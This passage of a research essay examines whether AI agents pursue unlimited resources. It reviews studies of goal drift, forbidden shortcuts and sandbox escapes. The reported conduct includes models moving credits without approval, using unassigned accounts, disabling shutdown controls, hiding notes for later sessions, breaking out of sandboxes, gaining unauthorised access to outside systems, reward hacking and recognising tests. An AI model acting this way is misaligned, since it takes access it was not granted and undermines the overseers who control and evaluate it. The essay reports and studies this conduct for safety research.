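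The experiment bears on the models' goals, since it compares the payoff a model was given with the one it acted on. But it doesn't show that the models had a goal of acquiring unlimited amounts. In the first run in the table, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions was adding 325 by step 99. A system trying to get as much as possible would have had little reason to increase the amount by five each time. This looks more like a model continuing a number sequence. Pihlakas and colleagues call this explanation self-imitation drift, in which the model predicts its next action from its recent actions instead of from its instructions.

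Self-imitation can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have disrupted the runs with a single target. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest several others. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models that more is usually better, and they may fall back on this when confused. Training may also have added separate objectives linearly instead of giving each diminishing returns. But with equal weights, a linear sum makes every division of ten units equally good, so it would permit neglecting one harvest without favoring it. A third possibility is that long, repetitive tasks gradually change a model's internal state. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues call an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time "goal drift", whatever the cause.

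One could test for self-imitation by showing a model the same state without the history of its own actions. If the model then returned to the target, the history would be the cause. Until someone runs this test, the safest conclusion from BioBlue is that describing a concave payoff to a model doesn't ensure that the model will keep acting on it. The experiment didn't test the proposal to train models on such payoffs.

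### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) bears more directly on the convergence claim. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is too small, and the agent can request an extension or move credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent can run a job under an account that it was not assigned and that has a larger quota. Other shortcuts involve disabling shutdown controls or hiding notes for future sessions.

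Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 210 runs per version. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The counts for six of the versions follow from the published differences between versions.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
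| Vague rule | 14 | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The shortcut's usefulness belongs to the technology side. When the shortcut was permitted but useless, the models almost never took it, which is some evidence that they otherwise took it for what it achieved. A separate review of the 86 cases found that the shortcut served the assigned task in 83 of them, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official procedure first. Blocking that procedure had the largest effect because it removed the alternative to the shortcut.

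Permission and monitoring belong to the cost side. Permission made shortcuts more common, while monitoring made no clear difference.

Changing the stated importance of the goal gave a more surprising result. The number of violations stayed at 4 when the instructions described success as critical, and it was 3 with an existential framing. An agent that weighs the gain from a shortcut against a fixed penalty should break the rule more often as the gain rises. Perhaps the models don't weigh gains against penalties in this way, or describing a task as critical may not make a model value it more. With so few cases, the test could also easily have missed a modest effect.

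Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official procedure blocked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then tried a policy reminder, a rule in the prompt and an approved way to report the problem, and each reduced that number to 4. The reporting option gave the agent an acceptable way to end the task without the shortcut, which fits the earlier point that better alternatives reduce the appeal of force.

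In one transcript, a model called GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from the other team. An agent whose payoff stops rising at a threshold would do this, but so would one whose payoff keeps rising if it expected a larger transfer to attract attention. The experimenters did not vary a price per unit or a limit on the amount, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

### How often models take access they were not given

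Other tests measure how often a model exceeds its permissions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 tests (21%), according to *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (Radar Digital, 2026).

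Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers actual intrusions. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and no others of similar severity. The search deliberately included many kinds of transcript, whether or not the model had internet access, so these figures don't show how often models take such opportunities when they have them. In all four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If the models believed the instructions, they may have underestimated the consequences of their actions.

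These rates measure how often a model took something, not how much it took, what it gained, or what it would have done if taking it had required giving up more or less. They therefore don't show the shape of a payoff. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that what lies outside the sandbox is worth less to Mythos 5.2 (the goal), that it can finish more tasks without leaving (the technology), or that a violation is a larger loss for it (the cost). It could also mean that Anthropic trained it to refuse more reliably.

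### When one more tool completes the set

The technology side is easier to measure because experimenters can change an agent's resources and see what happens. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, did this with tools such as database searches. In their main model, a task needs a particular set of tools, so the payoff from a set $A$ is

$$U(A) = \mathbf{1}\{A \text{ contains every required tool}\} - \lambda \sum_{j \in A} c_j.$$

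The first term is 1 if the set is complete and 0 otherwise, $c_j$ is the cost of tool $j$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost.

Live tests on retail customer service support the idea of a threshold, because success rose steeply when agents had every required tool and then stayed roughly flat as they got more. Agents with exactly the required tools succeeded 67% of the time, but only 24% of the time after losing one of them. Agents with all seven available tools succeeded 58% of the time. Agents given an average of 4.4 tools by a stopping rule succeeded 67% of the time, although the difference from 58% could be due to chance.

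As with other thresholds, the best choice can then jump when the price $\lambda$ changes. If a task needs six tools that cost one unit each, the agent should buy all six at $\lambda = 0.12$ and none at $\lambda = 0.20$.

Marginal reasoning fails here for the same reason as in the battery example. The next tool is worth only the probability that it completes the set, which is zero for an agent that still lacks two. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their stopping rule to compare stopping now with the best longer list of tools. On the retail tasks at $\lambda = 0.12$, with equal tool costs, the rule's average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.300 for the best fixed number of tools.

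A separate program made these decisions, so the results don't show how many tools a language model would choose on its own. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that even leading models don't reliably find the cheapest plan when tasks get more complex or prices change. We can't infer a model's goal directly from its purchases if it often fails to buy what would serve that goal best.

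Training can produce a different mismatch, called *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a pattern across many training methods in which stronger optimisation keeps raising the score while the quality of the model's work levels off and then falls. The designers' payoff therefore has an interior optimum, at an intermediate level of optimisation. This is relevant to the model's goals because it may learn to value the score instead. But the pattern doesn't show that the model would acquire more money or computers, because the quantity being increased is optimisation.

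### Returns to computing power

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that language models improved smoothly as training used more computing power. When that power was used most efficiently, each tenfold increase reduced the prediction loss, a measure of error in predicting text, by about 11%. These are strongly diminishing returns, since each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

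But prediction loss is rarely what anyone wants for its own sake. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single error ruins it, and a system with $C$ units of computing power makes an error at each step with probability $0.5/\sqrt{C}$. The chance of finishing the task is

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{C}}\right)^{100}.$$

The chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.6% with 100 units of resources, 20% with 1,000, 61% with 10,000 and 85% with 100,000. Each unit between 100 and 1,000 adds, on average, almost four times as much to this chance as each of the first 100. Between 1,000 and 10,000, the average gain per unit is about a fifth of what it was between 100 and 1,000. Accuracy at each step improves smoothly, with diminishing returns throughout, but the chance of success has increasing returns at first because the goal requires all 100 steps to be correct.

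### Does AI research speed itself up?

Increasing returns could last much longer if better AI systems made it easier to build still better ones. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

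The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contradicts the October report's conclusion. The group forecast much earlier dates for highly capable AI, mainly because it estimated that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

These findings may both be right, since labs differ. But research can speed up without increasing returns. In Yudkowsky's model, research speeds up when $k$ is 0.5, but each round of improvement adds half as much as the one before, so the process levels off. In a process that keeps accelerating, the second round would add more than the first, and we can't tell whether it did from a single estimate of today's speed-up.

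DeepMind's steady index is also hard to interpret. If the lab used more computing and more AI assistance each year for the same annual gain, its returns were diminishing on the scale of that index, but they might not be on another scale. For example, when the logarithm of a quantity rises steadily, the quantity itself grows exponentially.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports more detailed measurements for a single project, in which AI agents spent several days trying to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in another model. The table gives the best score so far among the versions that passed a qualifying check.

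| Model to correct | First two hours | End of day one | Day three | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.19 | 17.13 | 18.25 | 21.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.18 | 20.19 | 38.66 | 38.66 |

The score for GLM-4-32B rose by about 5.6 points an hour at first, by 0.27 an hour over the rest of the first day, and by about 0.02 an hour over the next two days. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rates over the same periods were about 2.1, 0.73 and 0.38. Both runs show diminishing returns to time, although GLM-4-32B gained more after the third day than during the second and third days. A record of the best score so far tends to flatten in any case. The runs bear on the technology side, but they can't test whether research speeds itself up, because the agents were improving another model, not themselves.

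### How to tell a corner solution from a refusal

None of these experiments distinguishes a corner solution from trained refusal. An agent may take none of a resource because the drawbacks of taking any outweigh the benefits, or because it was trained never to take the resource without permission.

In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut was always forbidden when the official procedure was blocked, and the models did not take it in 82% of those runs. A small addition to the study, a version with the procedure blocked but the shortcut permitted, would show how much of this restraint came from the rule. If nearly every model then took the shortcut, the rule would explain most of the restraint.

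A fuller experiment would also vary the price. Suppose an agent needs 10 computing credits to finish a task worth 100 points, and it pays for credits in points. The experimenters change the price and whether the rules permit the purchase. The table shows how many credits four kinds of agent would buy.

| Agent | Permitted, price 10.1 | Permitted, price 9.9 | Forbidden, price 8 | Forbidden, price 6 |
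|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no use for the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Considers only the price | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counts breaking the rule as a loss of 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuses anything forbidden | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All four agents abstain in the first column, but each has a different row. An agent that counted breaking the rule as a loss of 200 would still look like one that always refuses, because the task is worth only 100. The experimenters would also have to raise the task's value to see whether a large enough gain led the agent to break the rule.

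To find the shape of the payoff, researchers could then offer the agent 1,000 credits at a low price and tell it that it may buy as many as it wants. An agent with a satiable goal would buy 10, or a few more as a margin of safety, while one with increasing returns would buy them all. Without permission, either agent might refuse to buy, which would hide this difference.

The experiment works only if the points influence the agent's choices. BioBlue suggests that a model can lose track of a reward it has just read, so the experimenters should start each choice in a new conversation and check that price affects permitted purchases. They would also need to look for signs that the model recognised the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases of this in their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A sandbox experiment with 1,000 credits also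 can't reveal a threshold at the scale of a data centre.
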